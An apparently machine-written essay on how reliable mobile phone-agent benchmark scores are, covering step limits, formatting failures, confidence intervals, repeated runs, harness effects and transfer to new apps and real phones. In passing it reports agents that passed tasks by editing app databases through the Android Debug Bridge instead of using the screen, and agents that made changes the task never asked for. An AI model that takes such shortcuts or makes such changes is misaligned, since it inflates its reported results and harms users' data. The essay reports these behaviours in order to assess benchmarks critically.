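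The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) shows the effect of raising the step limit on MobileWorld, a benchmark of long tasks that often span several apps. A 27-billion-parameter model completed 82.1% of the tasks within 50 steps and 85.5% within 100. Doubling the limit added only 3.4 points, but that is nearly as large as LLaMA-3-70B's lead over GPT-4 on WikiHow.

A builder can avoid choosing a single limit by reporting

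S(L) = share of tasks completed in at most L steps

One set of episodes with a limit of 100 steps gives S(L) for every L up to 100, as long as the agent doesn't adjust its behaviour to the limit. The WikiHow episodes stop at step 15 and don't show what the agent would have done next, so extending those results to higher limits would require running the models again.

### Replies that the harness can't read

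The WikiHow harness requires a line of reasoning followed directly by a line containing an action. When GPT-4 answered a question, it tended to put a blank line between the two, which made the reply invalid. It did this much less with other actions, so the error mainly affected the question tasks. GPT-4 completed three of those 40 tasks.

This formatting fault may have decided first place. GPT-4 completed 65 tasks in total and LLaMA-3-70B completed 71. If the harness had ignored blank lines, GPT-4 would have tied by getting nine answers right instead of the three it got. Four other models in the table got more than nine.

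Weaker models had broader trouble producing valid actions. LLaMA-2-7B's actions were invalid 81.27% of the time. Typical errors included inventing a command such as SHARE, or writing "ANSWER:" before the text instead of putting the text in brackets. If every invalid reply uses up a step, this model had about three usable actions per episode, barely enough for the shortest tasks.

The AgentLM models made far fewer such errors than the LLaMA 2 models they are based on:

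| Size | Invalid actions, LLaMA 2 | Invalid actions, AgentLM | Success rate, LLaMA 2 | Success rate, AgentLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 81.27% | 15.44% | 4.00% | 12.67% |
| 13B | 33.99% | 13.45% | 11.33% | 14.67% |
| 70B | 29.87% | 3.12% | 20.00% | 30.00% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to better formatting. That is plausible, but the extra training could also have taught the models to plan or navigate better. The 7B model is the clearest evidence that correct formatting isn't enough to complete the tasks, because it still failed 87% of them when most of its actions were valid.

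A formatting error should count as a failure for a developer who plans to use this exact harness, because the user's task would fail, but not for someone asking whether GPT-4 can find an answer in an article, because a small change to the harness would remove the problem. A benchmark can serve both readers by reporting the strict success rate and the share of invalid replies, and by rescoring the replies whose meaning is obvious.

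### How the mix of tasks affects the ranking

The overall success rate is a weighted average of the rates for each type of task:

success rate = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃

Here *sⱼ* is the agent's success rate on type *j*, and *wⱼ* is that type's share of the tasks, which the builder chooses.

Suppose the WikiHow set had 100 cross-page tasks, 25 in-page tasks and 25 questions, and each model kept its success rate for each type. GPT-4 would then score

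(100 × 61.02% + 25 × 50.98% + 25 × 7.50%) / 150 = 50.4%

and LLaMA-3-70B would score 47.8%. GPT-4 would come first without any change in what either model can do.

| Mix of tasks | GPT-4 | LLaMA-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual (59, 51 and 40) | 43.3% | 47.3% |
| Mostly cross-page (100, 25 and 25) | 50.4% | 47.8% |
| No questions (59 and 51) | 56.4% | 51.8% |
| Equal weight for each type | 39.8% | 46.4% |

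Nobody has measured how often people ask for each kind of help in the WikiHow app, so none of these mixes is the correct one. A developer with those figures could use them to weight the published results by type. The builder should set the weights before testing any agents, because someone who already knows the results could pick a mix that favours a particular model.

### How uncertain a four-point lead is

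LLaMA-3-70B's lead over GPT-4 is 71 successes to 65, each from a single run of 150 tasks. The standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves a score. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool and their results are independent, it is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the success rate. This gives 4.0 percentage points for GPT-4 and 4.1 for LLaMA-3-70B. Treating the two results as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

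√(4.0² + 4.1²) ≈ 5.7 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side, so the difference could plausibly be anything from 15 points in LLaMA-3-70B's favour to seven in GPT-4's, and the test doesn't show which model is better.

The simple formula fails for rates close to 0 or 100%. It gives an interval that starts below zero for GPT-4's three correct answers out of 40. The Wilson interval, which Rawles and colleagues use in their tests of AndroidWorld, avoids this problem and gives a range of 2.6% to 19.9% for the same GPT-4 result.

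The true interval is even wider, because the 150 tasks follow only 13 chains and an agent's results on tasks from the same chain tend to be similar.

A researcher with the individual results can estimate this effect without assuming a correlation. The researcher draws 13 chains at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the tasks in each, and calculates the difference between the two models. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. *AndroidFlux* similarly resampled whole episodes instead of individual model runs when comparing ways of helping agents recover from errors, because every model attempted the same episodes. With only 13 chains, the interval for WikiHow would still be rough.

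### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

The calculation above ignores the fact that both models attempted the same tasks. A paired comparison uses this information. Tasks that both agents complete, or both fail, don't help to separate them, so only the disagreements matter. If agent A alone completes *b* tasks and agent B alone completes *c*, then

difference = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

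When two agents usually succeed and fail on the same tasks, *b* and *c* are small and the comparison becomes more precise.

The WikiHow totals don't show which individual tasks each model completed, but they do set a minimum number of disagreements:

| Type | GPT-4 | LLaMA-3-70B | Fewest possible disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-page | 36 | 29 | 7, all won by GPT-4 |
| In-page | 26 | 28 | 2, all won by LLaMA-3-70B |
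| Questions | 3 | 14 | 11, all won by LLaMA-3-70B |

The models therefore disagreed on at least 20 tasks, and with exactly 20 the split would be 13 to 7. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 26% of the time. More disagreements with the same six-task lead would be weaker evidence, so a paired comparison can't separate the models even in the most favourable case.

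The same reasoning applies to three more recent agents, for which Stanford's AIMS lab has collected task-by-task AndroidWorld results. AutoDevice completed 110 of the 116 tasks, DroidRun 106 and FinalRun 89. Even if DroidRun completed no task that AutoDevice missed, so that the two differed on only four tasks, one of two equally capable agents would win all four by chance one time in eight.

DroidRun's lead over FinalRun is much more secure. DroidRun failed ten tasks, and FinalRun also failed at least one of them, transcribing text from a video. FinalRun therefore completed at most nine tasks that DroidRun failed. If it completed all nine, DroidRun completed 26 that FinalRun failed. Two equally good agents would produce a split that uneven less than one time in a hundred.

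### Repeated runs

The WikiHow results come from single runs, but other benchmarks show how much scores can vary between runs. Rawles and colleagues tested their agent, M3A, on AndroidWorld with three random seeds, which fill the task templates with different values. It scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%.

They also ran some tasks 20 times each. With one fixed seed, the agent failed every attempt to add or edit certain entries, but with varied seeds it completed some of the same tasks fairly often. A developer who always uses the same seed might conclude that an agent can't edit notes when it only has trouble with one note.

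Scores can change even when the seed stays the same. In *AndroidFlux*, six models each attempted AndroidWorld four times with identical settings. MAI-UI-8B completed 60 tasks every time, but Qwen3-VL-8B completed between 60 and 66, a range of 5.2 percentage points. One cause is that the harness may capture the screen mid-animation. Another is that recently used apps and files move to the top of menus, so one task can affect the next.

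More runs reduce this kind of noise, but they can't make up for a small set of tasks. Let *pᵢ* be the agent's chance of completing task *i*. If V is the variance of these chances across tasks, M is the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), and the agent attempts each task *k* times, then

standard error = √((V + M/*k*) / *n*)

Suppose an agent always completes 50 of 150 tasks, always fails another 50, and has an even chance on the rest. Its score has a standard error of 4.1 percentage points after one run and 3.5 after four. More runs can't reduce the error below 3.3 points, because the builder might have chosen 150 easier or harder tasks. Repeated runs help more when comparing two agents on these particular tasks, because the choice of tasks then no longer adds to the error.

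### Best-of-k scores

Repeated attempts also let developers choose among several definitions of success. A score called pass@k counts a task if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k counts it only if all of them do. For a task with success chance *p*, and independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

pass^k = *pᵏ*

An agent with a 50% chance of completing each task has an average success rate of 50%, a pass@3 of 87.5% and a pass^3 of 12.5%. An agent that completes the same half of the tasks every time scores 50% on all three measures. The second agent is much safer for a user who can't easily undo a wrong order or a deleted file.

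*Coati* (Ying, Shi et al., 2026) reports three trials of the phone agent Coati on AndroidWorld. The agent scored 89.7%, 87.1% and 82.8%, and it succeeded in all three trials on 81.9% of the tasks. The developers could therefore have reported about 82% (pass^3), 86.5% (the average) or at least 89.7% (pass@3) from the same episodes. They use the average as their main result.

Publishing only the best complete run similarly raises the reported score. The best of three runs is typically about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, which is three points for Coati. Readers should therefore check whether a score comes from one attempt per task and whether the developers chose it from several complete runs.

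### AndroidWorld, from 30.6% to above 85%

When AndroidWorld appeared in 2024, the best agent completed 30.6% of its tasks and people completed 80.0%. The July 2026 paper *HyMobileAgent* (2026) gives a score of 82.6% for a new agent. LLM Reference, a website that collects published scores, lists 85.1% for H Company's Holo4-27B that September, and Ying and colleagues followed with 86.5% in November. This table also includes two of the earlier results they list:

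| Date | Agent | Success rate | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | M3A with GPT-4 Turbo | 30.6% | 1 |
| January 2025 | UI-TARS-72B | 46.6% | 1 |
| August 2025 | Mobile-Agent-v3 | 73.3% | 1 |
| July 2026 | HyMobileAgent | 82.6% | Not stated |
| September 2026 | Holo4-27B | 85.1% | Average of 2 to 4 |
| November 2026 | Coati with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.5% | Average of 3 |

AndroidWorld's public leaderboard lists even higher scores. In October 2026, its top seven entries ranged from 97.4% to 100%, each from a single trial.

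A rise of more than 50 points is too large for any plausible error to explain, so agents have improved greatly. But the exact size of the rise is uncertain, because the test also changed. On November 18, 2024, Rawles and colleagues reset the step limits to about twice the number of steps that people needed on average, to give agents enough time while making the benchmark cheaper to run. The 30.6% result dates from before this change, so the agent was probably tested under different step limits from those used for the later results.

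A score above 80% also doesn't prove that an agent uses a phone better than a person does. The tasks' checks are strict, and some reject reasonable results. People may also fail because of a slip they would notice in everyday use. To score 100%, an agent has to pass the faulty checks too. It may get lucky with the random values, or its developers may have repaired the checks or adapted the agent to them.

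The benchmark also has little room to distinguish agents near the top of the scale, where a score of 97.4% means only three failures in 116 tasks.

### The same model in different harnesses

To isolate the effect of agent design, Ying and colleagues ran Coati and three open-source agents with the same model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the same task values and official step limits. Over three trials each, Coati averaged 86.5% and Artemis 77.6%. FinalRun scored 59.9% and Midscene 59.1% in one trial each.

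The developers of these rival agents had reported scores of around 90%. Ying and colleagues give two main reasons for the gap. First, the released versions allow up to about 120 steps per task, whereas the official limit for a simple task is about ten. Most of the rivals' failures in the new test came from reaching the limit. Second, some agents had completed tasks by editing an app's database through the Android Debug Bridge instead of using the screen. An agent installed as an ordinary app can't do this.

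The comparison is fairer than one between headline scores, but it isn't neutral, because Coati's developers ran it and had already used AndroidWorld to improve their agent. After an earlier version scored 72.4%, they studied its 32 failures and made three changes, including a wait for newly opened apps to finish loading, which recovered nine of the failed tasks. These changes are sensible and should help elsewhere, but the rivals weren't tuned in this way under the official limits. Midscene also had to run with a different reasoning setting because the model's provider rejected its default.

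Combining this test with others shows how far the harness can move a model's score:

| Model | Harness | AndroidWorld success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | A prompt written for Qwen3-VL | 49.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | FinalRun | 71.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | MobileRun | 81.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | A prompt written for Qwen3-VL | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | FinalRun | 59.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Coati | 86.5% |

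The Gemini 3.0 results and the 62.1% come from *AndroidFlux*, and the other two from Ying and colleagues. In the same test environment, Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 33 points higher with MobileRun, which reviews its progress and revises its plan, than with the borrowed prompt. Switching to the newer model and keeping the borrowed prompt added only 13 points.

FinalRun did worse with the newer model than with the older one. The strict step limits in the second test are a more plausible cause than the model itself. The newer model did better with the borrowed prompt, so it is unlikely to be worse at operating a phone.

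Published scores can also be hard to reproduce. *AndroidFlux* lists 81.9% as the reported score of Qwen3.8-27B, but the model completed only 54.3% of tasks in the paper's own run. For FinalRun the figures were 97.4% and 71.6%, although the second run may have used a weaker model. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, however, rose from a reported 69.4% to 75.9% on a standard emulator.

Scores also depend on how the agent accesses the phone. *HyMobileAgent* lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 56.0% on AndroidWorld. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports 71.8% for the same model with Claude Code, a program that lets it control the phone by typing commands. Claude completed more of the tasks this way, but that doesn't show it had become better at reading a screen and tapping the right button. To compare two models at that skill, a researcher needs to give them the same kind of access, the same step limit and a harness that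 can read both models' replies.

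## Whether scores carry over to other apps and real phones

Someone who sees on a leaderboard that an agent completes 85% of its tasks may expect it to complete about 85% of their own requests. For that to be true, the score has to survive at least five changes:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The values in a template | A different contact or article title |
| The template | A different kind of request in the same app |
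| The app | A calendar app from another developer |
| The conditions | A phone call in the middle of the task |
| The device | A real phone with real accounts |

Researchers have mostly tested these changes separately and with different agents, so their results don't give a single figure for how much to lower every score.

### New values and new templates

Changing the values in a task seems to matter least. AndroidWorld, by Rawles and colleagues, can generate millions of different goals from its 116 templates. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested six agents four times each, with new values every time, in *MobileGym*, a simulated phone that runs in a web browser. Each agent's success rate typically varied by 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points, which chance alone could explain. But an average can hide individual tasks where the values decide the outcome, such as the AndroidWorld entries that M3A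 could edit with some seeds but not others.

New templates in the same apps also barely lowered average scores in the best available comparison. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) gives results for 13 agents, several of which had been tuned on AndroidWorld. They averaged 46.0% on AndroidWorld's own templates and 45.2% on the new ones. If the agents had merely learned AndroidWorld's tasks, they should have done much worse on the new templates, unless those were easier. Mobile-Agent-v3 did do much worse, however, completing 48.9% of the AndroidWorld templates but only 34.2% of the new ones.

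### One agent on four benchmarks

The results of Step-GUI-4B, a small model trained to operate screens, look much worse for the reader of a leaderboard. Cheng and colleagues list the first three of these scores, and Wu and colleagues measured the fourth:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 116 | 63.9% |
| AndroidLab | 138 | 47.8% |
| MobileWorld, tasks that use only the screen | 116 | 16.1% |
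| MobileGym | 256 | 12.9% |

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *MobileWorld* as a harder successor to AndroidWorld, where the best agents had scored above 90%. It has 201 tasks in 20 apps. The agent uses only the screen in 116 tasks, must ask a simulated user for missing information in 45, and can also call outside tools in 40, such as one that retrieves files from the code-hosting site GitHub. About 62% of the tasks involve more than one app, compared with 9.5% in AndroidWorld. An agent built on GPT-5 took an average of 27.8 steps per task, compared with 14.3 in AndroidWorld.

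MobileWorld also includes types of apps that AndroidWorld lacks. Its developers replaced commercial services with open-source ones, such as Mattermost for the workplace chat service Slack, and ran the servers themselves. The server records when an agent sends a message or changes a shopping basket, so a program can check the result. The WikiHow snapshot doesn't allow this kind of check for article ratings.

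Kong and colleagues list the same 16.1% for GELab-Zero-4B, a model from the same company as Step-GUI-4B, so the table may combine results from two versions of the agent. Either way, the score is about 48 points lower than on AndroidWorld. Harder tasks, unfamiliar apps, and tuning to AndroidWorld are all plausible causes.

Longer tasks can explain part of it. If an agent's chance of success shrinks by the same proportion with every step, then a score of 63.9% on tasks of 14.3 steps becomes

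0.639^(27.8/14.3) ≈ 42%

on tasks of 27.8 steps. The actual score was far lower. But the same formula predicts 37% for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 60.3% on AndroidWorld and 51.3% on MobileWorld according to Cheng and colleagues. The calculation is crude, since the step counts come from one agent and include failed episodes, and Gemini's two scores may come from different harnesses. Still, MobileWorld clearly isn't harder by the same amount for everyone. Two agents with similar AndroidWorld scores ended up 35 points apart.

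Tuning to AndroidWorld could explain that difference, but so could a small model's limited ability to keep track of a long task. Qwen2.5-VL-7B helps separate the two explanations because it has had relatively little training for operating screens. Its success rate fell by about 70%, from 25.5% on AndroidWorld to 7.7% on MobileWorld, which is close to Step-GUI-4B's 75% drop. Tuning is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the drop.

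In MobileGym, Step-GUI-4B completed 21.4% of tasks that consist of an ordered series of actions, but only 0.4% of those that require carrying information between apps. It would presumably also do poorly in MobileWorld, where cross-app tasks are common. Kong and colleagues describe an agent that had to rename every file in a folder, failed to keep track of which ones it had finished, and began renaming them again.

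Training still makes a difference. UI-Venus-1.5-8B and MobileAgent-v3.5-8B are the same size and use the same base model. UI-Venus scores slightly higher on AndroidWorld (73.7% against 71.6%) but about half as high on MobileWorld (17.1% against 33.3%), which has longer tasks. MobileAgent-v3.5 may have benefited from familiarity with MobileWorld, since both come from Alibaba.

### Changing only the app

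Comparisons between benchmarks can't isolate the effect of an unfamiliar app, because the tasks change too. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* comes closer by moving each task template to other apps of the same kind. The success rate of the 13 agents fell from 46.0% to 32.7% on AndroidWorld's templates and from 45.2% to 31.4% on the new ones, a loss of roughly 30% of their successes in each case.

The two losses are nearly equal, so tuning to AndroidWorld's task wording or templates is a poor explanation. Tuning to its apps is harder to rule out, because both sets of templates start in those apps, where an agent may have practised. Some of the replacement apps may also be harder to use. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026), a paper on adapting agents to new apps, cites work by Gu and colleagues in which practice in an unfamiliar app improved agents' results there. This suggests at least part of the loss comes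 from unfamiliarity.

If Step-GUI-4B lost a typical 13 points from a change of app, that would explain about a quarter of its fall on MobileWorld and most of its 16-point fall on AndroidLab, although AndroidLab also has different tasks and success checks. Harder tasks probably explain most of the remaining fall on MobileWorld.

Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking General Mobile Assistants in Challenging Real-World Scenarios*, provide further evidence that harder tasks can have such a large effect. Their 300 tasks share one collection of apps, including seven that the team adapted for shopping, food delivery, travel and other services. The tasks come in four levels:

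| Level | Tasks | Qwen3.8-Max, the best model overall | Best result by any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 73 | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Several operations, usually in one app | 129 | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Several apps that depend on each other | 78 | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| Incomplete requests across four to seven apps | 20 | 10.0% | 20.0% |

In one task at the hardest level, the agent must check a poll for the kind of product a group wants, find the budget in an email, choose an item in a shop and put the delivery in a calendar. The best result at this level is four tasks out of 20, which is little evidence of which model is best. But a drop from 93% to 53% within the same collection of apps is too large to be chance.

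Scores also varied among the new apps. Averaged over the eight models, agents completed about 20% of the required subtasks in the travel app and 55% in XiaoShiLiu, an app for sharing lifestyle posts. They did much better in the food-delivery app, which was also new to the benchmark. An unfamiliar app is therefore not always difficult, and the average loss of 13 points does not reliably predict the loss in any particular app.

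Low scores on long tasks also don't last. The model in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* later passed 80% on MobileWorld.

### Interruptions during a task

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, built AnTrap, a benchmark that tests whether agents can recover when something goes wrong. They extended AndroidWorld to 236 tasks and ran each one both normally and with a disturbance. A program between the agent and the phone creates ten kinds of disturbance, including opening a pop-up window, freezing the screen, sending the agent back to the home screen, and moving a tap away from its target. The team checked that the tasks could still be completed despite the disturbances.

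These are some of the success rates, in percent:

| | No disturbance | Average with disturbances | Unexpected window or alert | Sudden jump out of the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1 | 93.4 | 94.1 | 92.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2 | 66.5 | 64.8 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 61.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.1 | 47.7 | 43.2 | 26.3 |

The human participants' results show that the disturbances rarely made a task impossible. All 16 models scored lower on average when disturbed, by widely varying amounts. GUI-Owl-7B was 11 points behind Claude in normal conditions but 37 points behind after a sudden jump out of the app.

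These figures are pass@3 scores, so a user who makes only one attempt should expect lower success rates. On the other hand, AnTrap disturbs every episode in its second set of runs, which everyday use doesn't. If *c* is the success rate in normal conditions, *d* the rate with a disturbance, and *f* the share of episodes with a disturbance, then

expected success rate = (1 − *f*)*c* + *fd*

If an unexpected window appeared in one episode out of five, Claude's success rate would fall from 74.2% to about 72.3%. Forecasting performance on ordinary phones from AnTrap's results requires knowing *f*, the share of episodes in which a disturbance occurs. Some disturbances, such as the moved taps, also imitate an agent's own mistakes, which may already be reflected in its normal score.

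Training an agent on undisturbed tasks can raise its score on a leaderboard of such tasks while barely improving how it handles interruptions. When Gan and colleagues trained GUI-Owl-7B this way, its success rate rose by 6.8 points under normal conditions but by only 2.1 points when unexpected windows appeared. Training with those windows raised the latter rate by 11 points. Training with sudden jumps out of the app helped less, improving the model's success rate on them by only about three points.

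### Changed language, theme and screen size

*VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests both interruptions and changes in settings. It has 149 main tasks in 27 open-source apps, including the 20 used in AndroidWorld. The best agent, which used Gemini 3 Pro to plan actions and a second model to locate buttons, completed 36.9% of the tasks.

The agent completed 75.0% of the tasks with incoming calls, app crashes and other interruptions, the highest figure for any category of task. Gong and colleagues adapted these tasks from AndroidWorld, and the originals were probably easier than the rest of the benchmark, which may explain the high figure. The published results don't include the same tasks without interruptions, so they don't show how much the interruptions affected the success rate.

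The team directly compared performance across settings by creating four variants of each of 20 tasks: a Chinese instruction, a reworded English instruction, a dark theme, and a tablet screen. An agent passed the stability test on a task only if it completed the original and all four variants. Most agents passed on no tasks, and the Gemini agent passed on three (15%).

The Gemini agent's main problem was that it failed most tasks in every setting. It completed between five and seven each time, so Gong and colleagues' conclusion that agents are extremely brittle goes too far in its case. It couldn't have passed the stability test on more than five tasks, because it completed only five of the reworded ones. The agent that used GPT-5.1 in place of Gemini is a better example of brittleness, since it completed eight of the original tasks but only three with Chinese instructions and four on a tablet.

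Requiring an agent to pass all five versions also lowers its score because of ordinary variation between runs. An agent with an 80% chance of completing a task would pass all five only 33% of the time, even if the settings made no difference. To separate this variation from the effect of the settings, a researcher would have to run the original version five times as well.

### From a simulated phone to a real one

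MobileGym simulates 12 everyday apps and 16 system apps. Wu and colleagues used it to test whether what a model learns in simulation also works on a real phone. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B by reinforcement learning on 160 task templates, then tested it on 256 others. Its success rate in simulation rose from 9.4% to 22.2%.

The headline result is a much larger gain on a subset of these tasks:

| | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
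|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, all 256 tasks | 9.4% | 22.2% | 12.8 |
| Simulation, 59 selected tasks | 33.9% | 76.7% | 42.8 |
| Real phone, the same 59 tasks | 32.2% | 72.9% | 40.7 |

The real phone retained 95.1% of the gain. But the researchers chose the 59 tasks by looking at how the model had done in four simulated runs before training and four after:

| Result in simulation | Tasks |
|---|---|
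| At most one success before training, at least three after | 26 |
| At least three successes both before and after | 21 |
| Mixed results | 20 |
| At most one success both before and after | 189 |

They left out the 189 tasks in the last group because running them all on one phone would have been slow and there was almost no gain to reproduce. They also dropped eight of the other 67 because they couldn't run them safely or equivalently on a real phone.

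Using only these 59 tasks is a reasonable way to test whether a gain in simulation carries over to a phone, but it makes the gain look far larger than it was on the full test. On the phone, the trained model completed 43 of the 59 tasks, compared with 19 before training. If results on the other 197 tasks did not change, the 24 extra successes would be a gain of about nine percentage points across all 256.

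The researchers tried 15 of the 189 tasks on the phone, and the model failed all of them both before and after training. That fits the simulation results, but 15 tasks are too few to rule out success on a sizeable minority of the rest. An agent with a true success rate of 18% would still fail all 15 about one time in 20.

The 95.1% is also imprecise, because the gain on the phone has a margin of error of at least 12 points under the formula for paired comparisons. Anywhere from about two-thirds of the gain to all of it may have carried over to the phone. The experiment used one small model, one phone and one attempt per task, and Wu and colleagues present it as proof that transfer is possible, not as a comprehensive study.

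Within those limits, the result is encouraging because the simulated success rates on the selected tasks were within four points of the real ones, even though the real apps had different layouts and data. For example, the Reddit app required a label before it would accept a post, a requirement that did not appear in training. Before training, the model pressed the greyed-out "Post" button until it reached the limit of 60 steps. The trained model identified the missing label and finished in 22 steps.

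The eight dropped tasks are a more serious gap for anyone planning to use an agent with real accounts. Four involved permanent account changes or other actions the researchers couldn't undo, and the other four needed a history of meetings or messages they couldn't recreate. The simulation also leaves out fraud checks, slow servers and live recommendations. AndroidDaily tests agents on real phones, so its scores don't have to carry over from a simulation, but it has to rely on a model to score them.

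### What a WikiHow score can predict

A WikiHow score is most informative about other apps for finding and reading text, such as recipe, news or reference apps, where an agent also has to search, pick a title, scroll and follow links. But the 13 agents in *Same Tasks, Different Apps* lost about 30% of their successes when they switched to other apps of the same kind. At that rate, an agent that scored 60% on WikiHow would score about 42% on a similar app. This is only a rough estimate, because the experiment started from AndroidWorld's apps and the loss could be different for WikiHow.

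A builder could measure whether scores carry over to other apps by making a snapshot of a second website and reusing the task templates. A recipe site also has articles, authors and categories, so a chain such as home2search, search2article, article2author would need few changes. Comparing scores on the two sites would show whether an agent had learned to navigate articles in general or had picked up habits that only work on WikiHow, such as using the reference link to reach the bottom of a page.

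A high WikiHow score is much weaker evidence about how an agent will do in apps where it pays, sends or deletes things. The most similar tasks in the test are the 40 in which the agent bookmarks, shares or rates an article. If it opens the wrong article during one of these, it loses a step or two, whereas a wrong tap in a banking app could send money to the wrong person.

Even within MobileGym, the overall score poorly predicted performance on payment tasks. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro completed 52.0% of the 256 test tasks but none of the seven extra tasks that involved payments. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 58.8% of the test tasks and 64.3% of the payment tasks. Seven tasks are too few to rank agents reliably, but the contrast is large enough to show that payments should be tested separately.

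Success rates also don't measure unwanted changes. MobileGym records the full state of the simulated phone, so Wu and colleagues could compare it before and after each episode. Between 4.7% and 14.5% of episodes changed something the task didn't call for, and more successful agents didn't always cause fewer such changes. Qwen3.6-Plus had the third-highest success rate of nine models but the highest rate of unwanted changes. The WikiHow checks would miss this kind of error.

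The WikiHow test also gives an agent no reason to stop and ask before acting. When Wu and colleagues examined episodes with payments, account closures and bulk deletions, they found no explicit refusals. The strongest models usually carried out the instruction, and the weaker ones tried and failed. This isn't a fault in itself, since the tasks required those actions, but it means better navigation could make a careless agent more dangerous.

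A low WikiHow score is stronger evidence of how an agent will do in other apps than a high one. An agent that can't find a named article will probably also struggle to find the right product or recipient, unless it failed for a reason specific to the harness, as GPT-4 did with its blank lines. So a developer could use WikiHow to screen out weak agents with little effort, then test the rest on simulated accounts, checking for both the intended result and unwanted changes.
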